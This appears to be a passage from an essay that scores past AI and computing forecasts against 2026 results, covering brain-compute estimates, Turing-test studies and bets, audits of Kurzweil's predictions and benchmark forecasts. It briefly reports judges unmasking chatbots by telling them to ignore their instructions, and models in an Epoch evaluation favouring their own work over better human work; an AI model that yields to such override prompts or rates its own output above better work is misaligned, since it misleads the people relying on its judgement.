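Neither format is obviously the right one. Moravec was thinking of instructions on an ordinary processor, which makes 32 bits the more natural comparison. Bostrom allowed 5 bits for each signal between neurons, which is closer to the 4-bit figure. The card also needs a computer around it, and buyers have often had to pay well over the launch price. If the whole machine costs twice the card's launch price, the 32-bit speed for the same money is half of Moravec's figure, or one doubling short. His hardware forecast was therefore right to within a few years.

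Kurzweil expected personal computers to reach his higher figure around 2020, which was about ten or fifteen years too early. At the sixteen-month doubling time he gave in 2024, the 12-fold gap would take nearly five years from the card's launch to close, and the 190-fold gap would take ten.

Kurzweil also forecast that by 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in that year's money would match the brain. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) overstates how far this forecast missed. It uses an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and ran at 11 trillion operations per second, about 1,800 times too slow. Together, five of the best gaming graphics cards would have cost about $6,000 and reached 67 trillion operations per second, which is 300 times too slow.

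Supercomputers came closer to the forecasts. Bostrom had expected them to reach 10^17 operations per second, his upper estimate of the brain's power, between 2015 and 2024. According to the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers on 64-bit arithmetic, the American machine Summit passed that speed in June 2018, and the Japanese machine Fugaku passed 4 × 10^17 two years later. Kurzweil had expected 2 × 10^16 by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 reached it in 2013.

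These successes did little to help predict when capable AI would arrive. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 marks that arrival, it came 17 years after a supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, nine years after one passed Kurzweil's, and two years after one passed Bostrom's unrounded upper figure. Someone who had chosen the highest estimate and assumed no delay for software would have been nearly right. But nobody had a good reason to choose that estimate in 1997, and Bostrom thought it was probably too high.

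The comparison also left out a cost that turned out to be decisive. Operations per second determine whether a computer can run a mind at normal speed, but developers first have to train a neural network, and what matters there is the total number of operations. A brain that works at Moravec's rate for twenty years performs:

10^14 × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 operations

At Kurzweil's rate, the total is about 10^25 operations. OpenAI used 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3 in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. The brain estimates were therefore of some use as a rough guide to the scale of computing involved. However, the two brain-based totals differ by a factor of 200, and the models needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their training did not repeat a human education.

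Large language models got their abilities from training on text, and copying the brain contributed little. In 2024, when these models were already widely used, neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many.

### The Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 is the best-known capability forecast. Whether a machine passes depends on who the judges are and how long they have to question it.

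In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first made public in 2025. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as judges and as the human competitors, playing 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. In a later experiment, 205 online participants played 396 fifteen-minute games.

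Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a "persona" prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The percentages show how often the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
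| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

A machine passes if judges do no better than guessing, so a score of about 50% is enough. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges were not all guessing.

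The result is strong evidence that a machine can pass for human in a short chat, but weaker evidence about intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried this. Not knowing something was one sign that a witness was human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

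Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, objected that fooling ordinary people is different from fooling a trained judge (Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*). Jones and Bergen's study partly answers this, since judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. But using chatbots is not the same as practising to catch them, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, longer conversations and judges who get feedback.

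Kurzweil had agreed to harder terms. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A committee chooses three judges and three human competitors. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

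1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking condition is stricter than it looks, because a machine exactly as convincing as the people would fail about half the time, ignoring ties, by finishing in the bottom half. A session has at least three trials, which gives the machine more chances, but the rules do not specify how many it must pass.

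The judges would also have two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as in the longer experiment. A machine can keep up a persona for fifteen minutes with slang and a few invented details, but over two hours it has to remember those details and keep them consistent while a good judge returns to earlier answers and asks it to learn something new. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4.5, so this may no longer be a serious obstacle, but the published games do not show whether it is.

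No one has yet won the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), from the foundation that administers the bet, puts the stakes at $20,000. That year the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy, made headlines for supposedly passing the Turing test. Kurzweil tried the chatbot, was unimpressed and did not claim victory, although doing so would have suited him. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. They also gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040, the year Moravec chose.

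Kurzweil could still lose his bet because too few people try to pass the Turing test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Companies train their assistants to admit that they are machines, but the bet requires a machine that lies convincingly for hours. Anyone who wants an early test session has to pay for it, although the rules provide for a final one in 2029.

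### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also contains predictions for 2009 and 2019. They are a useful check on his method because there are so many of them and their dates have passed. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gave himself a very high score for 2009. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked nine volunteers to rate the same predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group rated them separately. In 2020, 34 volunteers used the same scale to rate the 2019 predictions, making 3,078 ratings.

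| Year and raters | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, second group | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 105 | About 24% | About 65% |

Kurzweil classed the remaining 12% of his predictions as partly correct. The volunteers could not decide about roughly a tenth of theirs.

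Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from how generously people read them. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something else. He also counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" although they were a few years early, arguing that he had specified decades, not years. This defence is weak because he himself says that inventors mostly fail by getting the timing wrong.

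The volunteers' score has its own problems. Many of the statements depend on one another, so a single mistake about virtual reality can produce several failures. In the 2019 audit, the volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false and all of which concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional calls. Some statements are also too easy to get right. Kurzweil wrongly predicted roads that guide cars on long journeys, but correctly predicted that local roads would still be conventional. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found that scoring his predictions was difficult and contentious.

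Even the lowest score may be respectable, since detailed guesses about the world ten years ahead are usually wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. The audits don't establish how good the predictions were, because they did not compare them with what other informed people expected in 1999.

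Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42% or 30% at ten years to about 24% at twenty, partly because some of his predictions were too early. He had predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019, and both were for a while in 2020, though because of a pandemic. The audits provide little evidence about 2029 in particular. One reader of the 2009 audit thought that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, citing speech recognition and machine translation. If so, his forecast for the Turing test may be more reliable than his average forecast.

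### Mathematics, ordinary work and Legg's date

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave one of the few forecasts from the period with a full probability distribution. In a December 2009 blog post, he wrote that the most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025. His average was 2028, because he thought it was more likely to arrive much later than much earlier. He put a 90% chance on it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when it did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

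Seventeen years later, his forecast had hardly changed. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is his term for a machine that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. His forecast is unusually stable; Moravec's dates slipped by about a year for every year that passed. But "roughly human-level" and "minimal" may not be the same standard, and Legg's company is trying to build the AGI he is forecasting.

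Whether AI is close to this standard depends on the kind of work. In mathematics, AI is well past it. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

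In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported much weaker results from six recent models on everyday tasks that its own staff had done. Epoch graded the work by hand, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

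A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Nobody can check in the same way whether a report addresses the right question or emphasises the right result. This probably explains much of the difference, and it makes successes in mathematics a poor guide to how soon AI will take over work that depends on judgement.

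Epoch's standard is higher than Legg's in one respect, because a typical person could not do the job of a researcher at Epoch either. A machine could therefore qualify as minimal AGI and still fail Epoch's tests. Two of the Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The model they had in mind, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that a player has to explore without instructions. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%. If the software around a model makes that much difference, a forecast also has to specify the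 set-up before anyone can judge whether it came true.

The order in which Moravec expected machines to acquire human skills has proved more accurate than most of the dates. Theorem proving came early, as he predicted, but social interaction came sooner than he expected, at least in writing, if Jones and Bergen's results are a fair measure.

### Who was wrong in 2025, and in which direction

The forecasts that failed in earlier decades were mostly too early, while recent failures have been too late. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reviewed what different groups had predicted over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but Todd thought their dates were about right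 if readers took "six months" to mean six to eighteen.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
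| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026, and in November with the Riemann hypothesis |

The researchers in the last row were asked in December 2024, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late for an event less than two years away. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

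Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread test scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from doing well. The general public and most experts were used to a slower field and had even less reason to expect a jump.

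His review calls for some of the same caution as Kurzweil's because he was partly judging his own work, though he was much harder on himself. It also favours things that are easy to measure, where AI is strongest. The cautious forecasters were right about the economy as a whole. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there has been none.

Older forecasts, such as Good's about the twentieth century, were still wrong even though superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025. But the review does weaken a common inference from the history of AI, that a later date is always the safer guess because enthusiasts were too early before. The superforecasters had the best general forecasting record, and they made the largest mistakes here by being conservative.

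### Missed targets and claims that cannot be scored

Yudkowsky's dates of 2005 and 2010 for superintelligence were targets for beating nanotechnology, though they look like the worst failures in the table. It is fairer to score the even chance he gave to his fear that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Nobody has built it sixteen years after that date. That miss alone doesn't show his odds were wrong, but he also expected AI in 2020 without special effort, and that date passed as well.

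Other forecasts of nanotechnology have done no better. Kurzweil expected nanobots in the bloodstream to provide a full defence against engineered viruses during the 2020s. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, people had to rely on vaccines, masks and distancing, though the decade still has three years left. De Garis expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. IBM researchers did this in a laboratory in 2017, at a temperature close to absolute zero, but no computer on sale stores data at close to that density.

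Moravec expected the human-level robots of 2040 to have 100 million MIPS of computing power, which robot builders can already buy. Since August 2025 Nvidia has sold a $3,499 computer for robots that it rates at about 2 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, twenty times his figure. The hardware arrived about fifteen years early, but the general-purpose household robot did not arrive by the date he gave, so computing power was not what held robots back.

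Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode will be one of the easiest open forecasts to check, because he said what to measure. He expected the world economy to double every few weeks or months, perhaps by 2075. It now grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 23 years, which is slower than the 15-year doubling time he started from.

Several of the best-known claims cannot be tested as clearly, including Kurzweil's prediction of 20,000 years of progress in one century and Bostrom's estimate of a less than 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033. Kurzweil's current version of the 2045 singularity is also hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure how far people have expanded their minds. Aaronson's guess that human-level AI will take many centuries or millennia can be proved wrong only if such AI arrives sooner, and it cannot be proved right within his lifetime.

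Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came after 2030, but he did not say how many abilities a machine must have to qualify. AI already exceeds every mathematician at some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but it still falls short of a competent employee at writing up research. People may therefore still disagree at the end of 2030 about whether he was right.
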